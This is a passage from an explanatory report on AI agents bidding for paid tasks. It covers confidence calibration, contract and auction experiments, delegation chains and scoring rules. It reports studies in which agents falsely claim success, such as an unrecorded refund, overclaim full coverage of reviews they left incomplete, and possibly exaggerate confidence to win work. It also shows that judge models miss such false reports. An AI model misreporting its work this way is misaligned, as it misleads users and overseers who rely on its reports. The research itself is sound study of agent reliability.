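If models acted on such estimates, too many would enter contests against copies of themselves. Suppose two copies can each pay $60 to compete for a $100 prize. If each is 75% confident of winning, each expects to gain $15, but if both enter, they lose an average of $10 each. However, the experiment tested 2025 models on debating, which is unlike most paid work. It doesn't show that agents would overrate themselves relative to rivals in a contest to repair software, and people often underrate themselves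 relative to others on hard tasks.

### Is a stated probability a belief?

A model might write "80%" because people often write that in similar situations, even if nothing inside it corresponds to a belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish between understanding degrees of belief as real mental states that help to cause behaviour (mentalism) and as a way of summarising consistent choices (behaviourism). They argue that researchers who call a model confident usually mean that it has such a mental state. They think it plausible that models have these states, but consider the evidence inconclusive.

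They also doubt that a reported number would reveal a model's belief, even if it had one. A model picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce 75% one time and 90% another. Asking many times helps, but the spread of answers depends on settings that the user chooses. This is a good reason to distrust a single estimate, but a weaker objection to the averages in these experiments, because random variation alone wouldn't push hundreds of estimates in the same direction.

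Measured overconfidence also depends on what the model is asked. Besides asking about confidence, *Beyond Confidence* derived success estimates from models' ratings of their ability and of the effort a task would take. On the standard tasks, GPT-OSS-20B overestimated its success by 17 points when asked about confidence, 14 when asked about ability and less than one when asked about effort. If the model has a single belief about its chances, at least two of these questions don't measure it accurately.

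Some evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence measures something other than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and rated their confidence, and later decided whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, confidence ratings usually predicted this decision much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The probabilities that the models assigned to the possible answers predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

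That result is weak evidence on its own. If a model withholds answers below some confidence cut-off, its stated confidence will predict its decisions well even if it is only an inaccurate estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision to answer, but predicted correctness barely better than chance. So stated confidence seems to include a readiness to answer that has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

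If a model's stated probability of success partly reflects its willingness to act, it should predict which contracts the model accepts, as Barkan and colleagues found. But every contract carried the same reward and penalty, so their experiment couldn't show whether models would require a higher chance of success when the penalty for failure was larger.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' decisions to answer a question follow their stated confidence. A right answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. Answering is worthwhile only above 91% confidence when the penalty is 10 points, and above 99% when it is 100. The models answered nearly every question, whatever the penalty. GPT-5 mini, for instance, was 67% confident on average on a set of very hard expert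 questions. When the penalty was at least 10 points, only 26% of its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied.

Barkan and colleagues offered the model a job and asked for a yes or no, while Wang and colleagues posed a question that the model could simply answer, and training may have given models a strong habit of answering. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents moving around simple grid worlds often had more reliable internal information than their actions reflected. These results suggest that an agent in a task market may not become more selective when a contract adds a large penalty, even if it chose sensibly at lower stakes.

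An owner can avoid that by having ordinary software compare the model's stated probability of success with the acceptance threshold. When Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-5 mini, its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09, which was still below the zero it would have scored by declining every question.

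## Experiments in which AI models accept contracts and bid

Applying the acceptance threshold in software doesn't help much if the model's forecasts are far too high. A model might lower its forecasts after failing at jobs it expected to finish. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering each model nine contracts in a row, each for one short Python program. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the program and then learned whether it worked, earning $1 if it did and losing $1 if it didn't. All earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the conversation.

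To control the odds of success, Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that every model tested at the time had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each sequence had nine contracts, and the experiment included one sequence for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts at every position were within the model's ability. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, as would one that declined every contract. A model that accepted only the solvable tasks would earn $0.50 per contract.

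Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers, the ideal share, and its profit had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate or its forecasts, and its average profit stayed near zero. Yet Sonnet 3.5 got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, while GPT-4.1 improved slightly.

### How caution raised profits

A model can earn more by accepting tasks more strictly, even if it ranks them no better. Suppose it earns $1 for each accepted task it solves and loses $1 for each one it fails. It gives five solvable tasks chances of 95%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 80%, and five unsolvable ones 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%. With a cut-off of 50%, which would be right if its forecasts were accurate, it accepts all ten and earns nothing. With a cut-off of 82%, it accepts four solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones and earns $2. The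 model is still overconfident, since its forecasts average about 85% when only half the tasks are solvable, but the stricter cut-off makes up for some of that overconfidence.

Sonnet 3.5 seems to have improved in this way. Its forecasts fell only a little, but it already required good odds, so a small drop was enough to push many contracts below its cut-off. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also raised their profits substantially, mostly by accepting fewer contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models still forecast success rates above 50% on the ninth contract, although half of the tasks so far had been too hard for them.

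Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were approximately rational given their inflated beliefs. Part of the evidence is that a cut-off for each level of accumulated profit reproduced nearly all the decisions. They also worked out how much each model appeared to value money. At the cut-off p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so if u(w) is the value of having earned w dollars,

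p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

A model with a cut-off of 70% therefore weighs a dollar lost about 2.3 times as heavily as a dollar gained. For every model, u rose with profit, as it should for anyone who prefers more money to less.

The second check could not have failed, because rearranging the equation shows that each extra dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times the one before it, which is positive for any cut-off p between 0% and 100%. The evidence is that the cut-offs fit the decisions. This evidence is weaker for a model that accepts nearly everything, because a low cut-off would fit its decisions even if the model ignored its forecasts.

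The instructions may also explain some of the caution, because they told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that without any instruction about a threshold, Gemma 3 27B answered questions unless its confidence was below about 39%. But when Wang and colleagues told models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, the models' behaviour barely changed.

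Real jobs would probably be harder to sort than these contracts, because Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed. This left out more than half of the benchmark, including the tasks on which models differed.

### Six models forecast their own repairs

Fradkin and Krishnan's MarketBench gave the models the description of each of the 93 software repairs and the tests it had to pass, but no record of their past results. The success rates came from attempts in which the models could run commands, test their patches and revise them.

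| Model | Success rate | Average stated chance | Tokens used | Tokens forecast | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | 55,969 | 1,801 | −0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 35,820 | 14,774 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 53,085 | 18,333 | +0.018 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | 3,970 | 2,647 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 25,036 | 2,909 | −0.195 |
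| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | 28,276 | 2,595 | −0.305 |

Brier skill compares a model's Brier score with the score it would get by forecasting its overall success rate for every task. A positive figure means the model's own forecasts did better. Only the two Claude models had positive figures, and both were small.

The models' success rates span about five percentage points, while their average forecasts span more than 31, so confidence is a very poor guide to which model is better. It is also a poor guide to which tasks a model will complete. If GPT-5.2 had answered 63.2% every time, its Brier skill would have been the same −0.195. Gemini would have done slightly better by answering 92.9% every time. Varying the forecast from task to task therefore didn't improve either model's overall score.

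The models were even worse at forecasting their token use. The median forecast was 19% of the tokens actually used. For Gemini alone, it was about 2%, according to *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a post about the project by Krishnan and Fradkin. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also found that coding agents systematically underestimate their token use. Forecasting is difficult partly because token use varies widely between runs and making the forecast itself uses tokens.

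### Did the most confident model earn the most?

Fradkin and Krishnan turned each pair of forecasts into a breakeven bid, with a $2 penalty for failure, and simulated auctions with one bidder each. For each task, the simulation drew 100 maximum prices between $0 and $1, with all prices equally likely. If the model's bid was lower than the maximum price, it won the task at that price.

| Model | Auctions won | Published profit per task | Profit with perfect knowledge |
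|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |

The last column shows what a model would earn if it knew exactly which tasks it could do and declined the rest. Gemini and GPT-5.2 completed the same share of tasks, but Gemini won almost 16 times as many auctions because it was more confident.

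Gemini's published profit is harder to believe. A model that wins at a given price and has a chance p of success expects to earn

p × price − (1 − p) × $2 − cost = p × (price − bid).

The two sides are equal because the breakeven bid already includes the failures the model expects. Fradkin and Krishnan say that realised profit "evaluates the same mechanically derived bid against the observed pass indicator". They probably replaced p on the right-hand side with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a success would earn the price minus the bid and a failure would cost nothing.

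The published averages fit this reading. Gemini's realised profit ($0.303) was 86% of the profit it expected ($0.353), and its success rate was 87% of its average forecast. If each failure had cost $2, Gemini would have had to fail on fewer than 9% of the tasks it won to earn that much. It failed on 19% of all tasks, and its forecasts were too uninformative to have helped it avoid most of those failures.

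The averages also give a rough idea of what Gemini would have earned with the penalty. Its bids averaged about $0.15, so it won at an average price of about $0.58. If it failed on 19.4% of the tasks it won, it earned

0.806 × $0.58 − 0.194 × $2 = $0.08

per task won, or about $0.07 per task offered. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts were close to its success rate, so the same correction should change its $0.080 much less. Gemini would then have earned about as much as Opus, not nearly four times as much.

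Both figures are probably still too high, because the bids include the cost of the tokens the models forecast they would use rather than the tokens they used. Gemini's remaining profit would disappear if tokens cost more than about $1.40 per million.

If this reading is right, the published measure can't show how much profit agents lose by being overconfident. A model that reported a 100% chance of success on every task would bid only its computing cost, and its published profit would equal the profit with perfect knowledge, however often it failed. The auctions are good evidence that overconfident agents win more work, but not that they earn more from it.

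Gemini probably stayed profitable only because the tasks were easy. On the harder repairs that Kaddour and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 99% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. With those figures, it would lose about $1.42 per task offered under MarketBench's auction rules with the penalty charged.

### What underconfidence cost

Overconfidence wasn't the most expensive mistake in these auctions. A model that completes 80.6% of tasks and forecasts an 80.6% chance of success on each one would bid $0.48, win 52% of the auctions and earn about $0.11 per task offered, before computing costs. By the same calculation, Gemini's overconfidence cost it about $0.04 per task.

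A model that always forecast 63.2%, GPT-5.2's average forecast, would bid $1.16 and never win, because no price in the simulation was above $1. GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of auctions because its forecasts varied. Even if it had received $1 for each task it won and never failed, it would have earned only $0.054 per task auctioned. Its underconfidence therefore cost it at least half of the $0.11 per task it could have earned by knowing its average success rate.

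Underconfidence was costly because the models' true chances of success were near the threshold for accepting a task. With a $2 penalty for failure, that threshold is 67% when the price is $1 and 80% when it is $0.50. A model that has an 80% chance of success but estimates it at 63% will decline all of these tasks if it acts on that estimate, even though it should accept many of them.

An agent still gains much less from knowing its average success rate than from knowing which tasks it can do. If GPT-5.2 had known exactly which tasks it could do, it would have earned $0.385, more than three times the $0.11.

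### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Several models that underestimated themselves in MarketBench belong to families that greatly overestimated themselves in other tests. Kaddour and colleagues tested two of the same models, and a coding version of a third, on harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. The table compares the forecasts the models made before they began work.

| Model | MarketBench: forecast | MarketBench: success | SWE-bench Pro: forecast | SWE-bench Pro: success |
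|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on SWE-bench Pro) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |

Success rates were 46 to 59 percentage points lower on the harder tasks. Opus's forecast was only 12 points lower, and the other two models' forecasts were higher. If Opus's forecast changed linearly with its success rate, Opus would forecast accurately on tasks where it succeeds about 75% of the time, underestimate itself on easier tasks and overestimate itself on harder ones.

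Michael and colleagues explain this pattern, which also appears in people, by the fact that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does as tasks get harder. Forecasts are therefore too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones, even if the model has no general tendency toward overconfidence. At the easiest level of their age-at-death test, where a guess only had to be within 20 years, the models' stated confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability of being right was 92.0%.

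The wording of MarketBench's question could also explain some of the underconfidence. The question was about completing the task "in one attempt", but in the runs that determined success, an attempt could include many rounds of testing and revision. A forecast for a single patch, written without running it, would reasonably be lower. The token forecasts support this explanation. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini forecast fewer than 3,000 tokens, about enough for one short reply, and used more than 25,000. The Claude models forecast five to seven times as many tokens as these two, and their forecasts of success were much more accurate.

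This can't be the full explanation, because Gemini expected to use the fewest tokens and was still the most confident. In *Agent, Know Thyself!*, Krishnan and Fradkin also warn against giving the Claude models much credit, since their forecasts may have suited this set of tasks by chance. Opus forecast 64% success on SWE-bench Pro but succeeded 27% of the time, which suggests that they are right.

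### Showing models their own record

As a simple correction, Fradkin and Krishnan showed the model a short history card before each forecast. The card listed the model's success rate on the other tasks, its average past forecast, and how far it usually underestimated its token use. If the model had attempted at least five other tasks from the same software project, the card also included its results on those. For one repair, Opus's card showed an 81.5% success rate across 92 other tasks, an average forecast of 76.6%, and actual token use of 2.4 times its estimate.

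Across the six models, the average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true success rate of 79.0%. Expected calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062, and Brier skill improved from −0.107 to −0.022. The median token forecast rose only from 19% to 25% of actual use, although the card included the size of the error.

Brier skill was still slightly negative, so even with the card, the models' forecasts were slightly less accurate than if they had predicted their average success rate for every task. The card corrected their overall confidence but didn't help them much to distinguish between tasks.

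Average published profit fell only slightly, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. Krishnan and Fradkin attribute this to the lack of task-by-task information. But if the profit measure doesn't charge for failures, it couldn't have shown much benefit anyway. Wins shifted from Gemini to the OpenAI models, and lowering Gemini's confidence would reduce its published profit even if it prevented expensive failures. Had the penalty been charged, the card might have raised profits noticeably, since a model that knows only its average can earn about $0.11.

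### A live market and a central router

The simulated auctions never put one model against another. For that, Fradkin and Krishnan built a small live market in which the same six models bid on 50 of the repairs. Each bid contained a requested payment and a stated chance of success, p, and the operator gave the task to the model with the highest score:

score = p × (value of the task − requested payment) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost.

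In each attempt, a model wrote a single patch and could not run the code or revise it. If the first model failed, a different one could try. The operator paid for the computing, and all the models had to bid on every task, so the experiment tested which model gets the work rather than whether agents take on too much.

Fradkin and Krishnan compared the market with two alternatives. One gave GPT-5.2 both attempts at every task. The other used GPT-5.2-pro as a central router, which received the tasks and information about the available models in a single call and assigned the work.

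| Who did the work | Environment | Tasks completed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Market, first run | Single patches | 29 |
| Market, second run | Single patches | 23 |
| Market with history cards | Single patches | 28 |
| Central router | Single patches | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | Single patches | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | Testing and revision | 37 |
| Best model for each task | Testing and revision | 42 |

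The first market run completed five more tasks than GPT-5.2 alone, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). The market could also draw on six models and send a failed task to a different one. To separate the effect of bidding from that of having several models, Fradkin and Krishnan gave the router the same six models and ran the market again. The router completed 27 tasks and the market 23, which *Agent, Know Thyself!* describes as a central planner beating the market.

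The results don't show that bidding was worse than central assignment, though they give no sign that it was better. The two market runs used nominally the same setup but differed by six tasks, more than the four that separate the router from the second run. The market averaged 26 tasks across its two runs, one fewer than the router. Fradkin and Krishnan warn that any single run of 50 tasks is imprecise.

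The same problem affects the history cards. In the live market, the card came with a stricter rule that each model had to start from its past success rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and go higher only if it saw direct evidence that the task was easier than usual. The models in the market then completed 28 tasks, which looks like a gain over the second ordinary run but not over the first.

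Fradkin and Krishnan blame the weak second run mainly on Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more tasks and often failed. An overconfident bidder should hurt a market in this way. But Gemini was also available in the first run, which had the best result of all the markets, so some of the drop was probably due to chance.

Gemini may also have exaggerated to get work, since stating a higher chance of success generally raised its score. *The Confidence Game* found that models given a reason to exaggerate also did so on real tasks, and that their confidence reports became less informative. But Gemini's forecasts also averaged 93% in the earlier test, when its answers had no consequences, so honest error seems more likely.

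The working environment mattered much more than the method of assigning tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 13 more tasks when it could test and revise its patches. In another run, GPT-5.2 worked through OpenAI's Codex software with twice the usual time limit and completed 35 tasks, but it used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million for the first market run. If the best results require this many more tokens, it is useful to know in advance which tasks need them. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should eventually bid with a schedule showing how their chance of success rises with the budget, though the models' current cost forecasts are far too inaccurate for that.

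### A market with specialised agents

*Diagon* reports better results for markets. Its 25 agents ran on five inexpensive models, and each had one of five private sets of instructions and tools, for work such as data science or documents and finance. The agents hired one another after comparing prices, written proposals and payment records. The quality-adjusted value of each completed task, minus computing costs, was 1.58 times as high as when each agent did its own tasks.

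Specialisation may explain much of this gain. An agent with data science tools has an advantage on some tasks, and its proposal can describe how it would use those tools. Such an agent can be useful to a buyer even if it can't accurately estimate its chance of success. MarketBench's models were all general-purpose and had similar success rates, so there was less difference between them for bids to reveal. But *Diagon* compared the market only with agents doing their own work, so a central router with information about each agent's speciality might have done as well or better.

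*Diagon* also tests whether competition removes bad bidders. Normally, the researchers removed the poorest agent every six rounds and copied the richest. When they removed three agents every three rounds instead, the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. Overconfidence may not have been the cause, since the contracts guaranteed contractors half of their winning bid even for bad work, and faster turnover gave agents less time to find reliable partners.

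## Delegation chains and records of agents at work

In *Diagon*, the agent that wins a contract hands the work to one temporary worker. Overconfidence can do more damage in longer chains. Suppose the engineer's repair job has five steps, each done by a different agent: reproducing the error, finding its cause, writing a patch, testing it and installing it. The job succeeds only if all five steps succeed.

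### How overestimates multiply

In a chain of five agents, each might predict a 95% chance of success on its step but succeed only 80% of the time. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the predicted chance of completing the whole task is 0.95⁵, or 77%, while the actual chance is 0.80⁵, or 33%. With ten steps, the predicted chance falls to 60% and the actual chance to 11%.

On the repair terms, where the acceptance threshold is 50%, this error doesn't harm an agent doing a single job. But an agent that takes responsibility for the whole chain expects to earn $44 per job and instead loses $28 on average. Each step would need an 87% chance of success for the chain to reach the threshold.

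If 80% is each agent's success rate when all the earlier steps have gone well, multiplying the rates gives the chain's success rate, whether or not the steps are independent. If 80% is each agent's success rate across all jobs, the chain's success rate also depends on how much the failures overlap. A chain of five agents succeeds on 80% of jobs if they all fail on the same ones, and on none if each fails on a different fifth. Some overlap is likely, because a badly written job is hard for every agent. If each agent succeeds 95% of the time on half the jobs and 65% on the other half, with failures independent within each half, the chain succeeds on 44% of jobs.

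Early mistakes can also make later steps harder. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that early errors compound in long plans when nothing shows whether the plan is sound.

Checking each step and repeating it if it fails can recover much of the loss. If the check is perfect and a second attempt has the same 80% chance of success, each step succeeds 96% of the time. But retrying doesn't help with a step the agent isn't able to do. The check may also be poor, as Claude Opus 5.5's was in the earlier test of reviewers. The table shows how each arrangement would affect the chain.

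| Five-step chain | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 77% | 33% |
| Perfect check, one retry | 99% | 82% |
| The same, but half of failures are permanent | 88% | 55% |
| Reviewer as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5, one retry | 80% | 38% |

Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the infrastructure for agent task markets, use a standard formula for this. If the errors of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the reviewers are worth about as much as

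n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Sun and colleagues also had models judge 72 answers that people had rated as not helpful enough. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of them, and Gemma 4 E4B rejected none of those 19. Requiring approval from both models reduced the number approved to 17, but only because Gemma gave no usable verdict on two answers. Gemma may miss the same problems as Qwen, or it may be lenient.

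### Hiring the most confident agent at every link

Agents could promise 95% even if they were unbiased on average. If ten agents each have a true 80% chance of success and make random errors like those in the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, the most confident one will promise about 95%. An agent that hires the most confident candidate at all five links will multiply together five promises that are all too high.

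An agent may also accept a job it can't do because it expects to pass it on. Suppose agent B takes the repair job, which pays $100 on success and costs $60 on failure. It spends $2 finding agent C, which will do the work for $80, paid only on success, and cover the $60 if it fails. B makes $18 if the repair works and loses $2 if it doesn't, so its acceptance threshold is only a 10% chance of success. B therefore has little reason to check whether the repair is feasible, and if C passes the job on in the same way, it has little reason to check either. Only the last agent has a strong reason to judge the task, and it may have won the job by being the most optimistic.

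Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar in long chains, where each agent could become "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". They mainly worry about agents passing on misunderstood or harmful instructions, but agents could pass on hopeless tasks in the same way. Agents on some job sites already subcontract, according to an updated version of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Nobody seems to have measured how often they accept work because they can subcontract it.

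### False reports of success

The agent that carries out a step is often the one that tells the agent at the top of the chain how it went. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines how eight models reported their results in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, where a database showed what each agent had done. In one example of what Advani calls false success, an agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it.

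The agents failed 1,730 times. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, 45% to 48% of failures were false successes (the paper's introduction gives 44% to 52%). In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also act and check the result, 3% of failures were.

This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but the evidence is limited. The 3% represents 15 cases in one type of task, and Advani doesn't claim that checking caused the difference. The study also identified false successes partly by phrases such as "successfully" and "refunded", which may work better for refunds and bookings than for phone repairs.

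The agents completed 82% of the tasks, so most of their success reports were probably true. If they reported every real success, about 7% of their success reports were false. This share rises when agents succeed less often. If the five-step chain reported 47% of its failures as successes, about half of its success reports would be false.

False reports of success also hide overconfidence. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time but reports 47% of its failures as successes will appear to succeed 89% of the time. If it forecasts a 95% chance of success on each task, its forecasts will look only slightly too high.

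Asking another model to read the conversation didn't help much in detecting false successes. Advani tried five models from 2025 or earlier as judges, with various instructions, and none achieved an AUROC above 0.65 (0.5 is guessing). They tended to accept conversations that ended with a confident message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on new tasks. If a person reviewed the 10% of conversations that looked most suspicious, the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes, while the best judge would catch 13%. But both methods are easy to mislead, and their verdicts changed in roughly 20% to 25% of cases when Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style.

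### Reviews that agents didn't finish

Newer models also misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models review collections of files, such as a software repository or a set of mathematical proofs, and report what they had covered. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

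In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, it falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted when they falsely claimed full coverage, compared with 32% when they covered every file. The agents made no forecasts, so the study measures false reporting rather than overconfidence about future success.

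Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 often gave parts of the review to subagents, which report back to the main agent. The two models falsely claimed to have completed 24 of the 43 incomplete reviews that used subagents (56%), compared with 63 of the 85 that didn't (74%). Because the models chose when to delegate, and did so more in some scenarios than in others, this comparison can't show that delegating made their reports more honest.

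Smyth and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they told six Claude and GPT models either to use subagents or to work alone. The table shows the number of reviews with each outcome, out of 600 per condition.

| Outcome | Working alone | Using subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 258 | 405 |
| Admitted a gap | 66 | 12 |
| Didn't mention a gap | 69 | 85 |
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 207 | 98 |

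Using subagents made complete reviews much more common and reduced the number of misleading reviews (the last two rows) from 276 to 183. But 94% of incomplete reviews were misleading with subagents, compared with 81% without them. The increase came from the Claude models, since more than 90% of the GPT models' incomplete reviews were misleading with or without subagents.

The main agent may not have known what its subagents had skipped. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. The gaps may also have been smaller and easier to overlook, because agents with subagents covered 97% of files on average, while agents working alone covered 87%. A principal who requires delegation is therefore more likely to get a complete review, but the agent is less likely to report any gaps that remain.

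### Who is responsible for a failed chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose assigning responsibility along the chain of contracts. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A holds B responsible for any failure, and B seeks compensation from C. B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. The signature proves who wrote the report, but A still has to trust that B checked the work properly.

In long chains, the user who gave the original instruction can't be expected to inspect every subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either take full liability for everything further down, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

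Full liability gives an intermediary a reason to judge the task. In the earlier example, B's threshold was 10% because C covered the penalty. If C can't pay, B has $20 to gain and $60 to lose, on top of the $2 search cost, and its threshold rises to 78%. The user also needs to know only that the job failed, not which link caused the failure.

But an overconfident agent will offer this insurance too cheaply. If it believes the five-step chain fails 23% of the time, it will expect the $60 penalty to cost it an average of $14 per job. The chain actually fails 67% of the time, so the true average is $40. A user comparing prices would tend to choose this agent, but its guarantee is worthless once it runs out of money. Performance bonds can secure payment, but only up to the amount of the bond.

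Someone also has to decide whether the job failed. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a company's proposal for settling disputes between agents, points out that a payment shows that money moved but not that anyone did the work. Deciding what went wrong is even harder when B tries to recover its losses, because a bad patch may have come from another agent's wrong diagnosis.

The main problem with stopping to ask is that it takes human attention. If each agent in the five-step chain stops once, 100 jobs produce 500 requests. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by habit, and that a person with little real control may be there only to take the blame. They suggest letting routine tasks through and requiring more attention when uncertainty is high.

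Stopping based on an agent's own uncertainty estimate works badly if the agent is overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro, which was nearly certain of success on Kaddour and colleagues' repairs, would almost never have stopped. It would be safer to base stops on fixed features of the task, such as its cost or whether anyone can undo the result.

Competition also discourages agents from stopping to check, since a rival that skips the check can offer a faster and cheaper service. Tomašev and colleagues would make some checks compulsory for tasks such as financial transactions. Reid and colleagues note that failures between different organisations' agents can be outside any one organisation's controls, so a single company may be unable to enforce such checks.

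### What deployed markets record

No deployed market appears to publish data showing which paid tasks agents accepted, which they declined and how the accepted tasks turned out. Without such data, nobody can tell how common over-acceptance is outside experiments.

Data on agent activity is plentiful. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) analysed 386,665 registered agent identities and 11.64 million payments made in 30 days through x402, a protocol for automatic payments. But according to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), these payments can't be used to measure adoption, because an interested party can manufacture them almost for free.

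Public ratings are no more useful for judging success. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for public registries that list agents and record feedback about them. On the three blockchains they examined, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. One false rating, costing less than six cents, was typically enough to raise an agent's average score to 90. The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on those blockchains by May 2026.

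A record that a client approved and paid for the work would be better evidence, but Sun and colleagues show that this record can be identical whether the work was right or wrong. They tested an escrow system, which holds a payment until an evaluator approves the work. In 12 constructed cases where the work didn't meet the requirements, the system paid every time if the evaluator's approval was enough, and never if a program had to check the work.

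Job sites for agents publish only fragments of the information needed.

- One site's blog post, *Numbers Never Lie*, analyses 147 completed contracts. Completed contracts can't show how many accepted jobs failed.
- On NEAR AI's job market, eric_clawdbot's listing, *Aggregate and analyze OpenClaw/Clawdbot reviews from all platforms*, attracted 50 bids. Bids there show a price, a delivery time and a star rating, but no estimated chance of success.
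- On AI Agent Store, a client complained that an agent took a job and disappeared. This could be over-acceptance, but it could also be a software fault or a scam.

The largest record of results comes from unpaid work on GitHub. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) submitted by coding agents. Projects accepted 71% of them, but only 43% of those from GitHub's Copilot. These figures leave out tasks that an agent declined or abandoned before submitting anything. They also include requests that succeeded with other people's help. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found that 15.4% of accepted requests had needed feedback or direct changes from a reviewer.

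Even a full record of accepted and completed jobs could be misleading. In the simulated markets of *BazaarBench* (2026), agents completed 75% to 83% of the deals they committed to, but 32% to 54% of all deals were completed but linked to at least one failure. To measure over-acceptance, a market would have to save each agent's forecast before the agent accepts or declines a job, and have someone else check the result.

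## Payment rules that reward honest confidence reports

A market that saves agents' forecasts and checks the results can also pay agents for forecasting well, but the most obvious payment rule rewards them for exaggerating. Suppose the engineer pays an agent $10 times its stated probability of success if the repair works, and $10 times one minus that probability if it doesn't. An agent that believes it has a 60% chance of success expects to earn $5.20 if it says 60% and $6 if it says 100%, so it does best by claiming to be certain.

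A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and a result into a payment. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can never expect to earn more than by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if she expects to earn less from any other report. They trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea back to at least Good in 1952.

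### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and result, gives a strictly proper rule. Write r for the reported probability and η for the payment for a perfect forecast. The agent receives η(1 − (1 − r)²) if it succeeds and η(1 − r²) if it fails. If it believes that its chance of success is q, it expects

η[1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r²] = η[1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²].

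Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = q. An honest report therefore earns the most on average, and a report that is off by d in either direction lowers the expected payment by ηd². If η is $10, an agent that believes its chance is 40% expects $7.60 if it reports 40% and $5.10 if it reports 90%.

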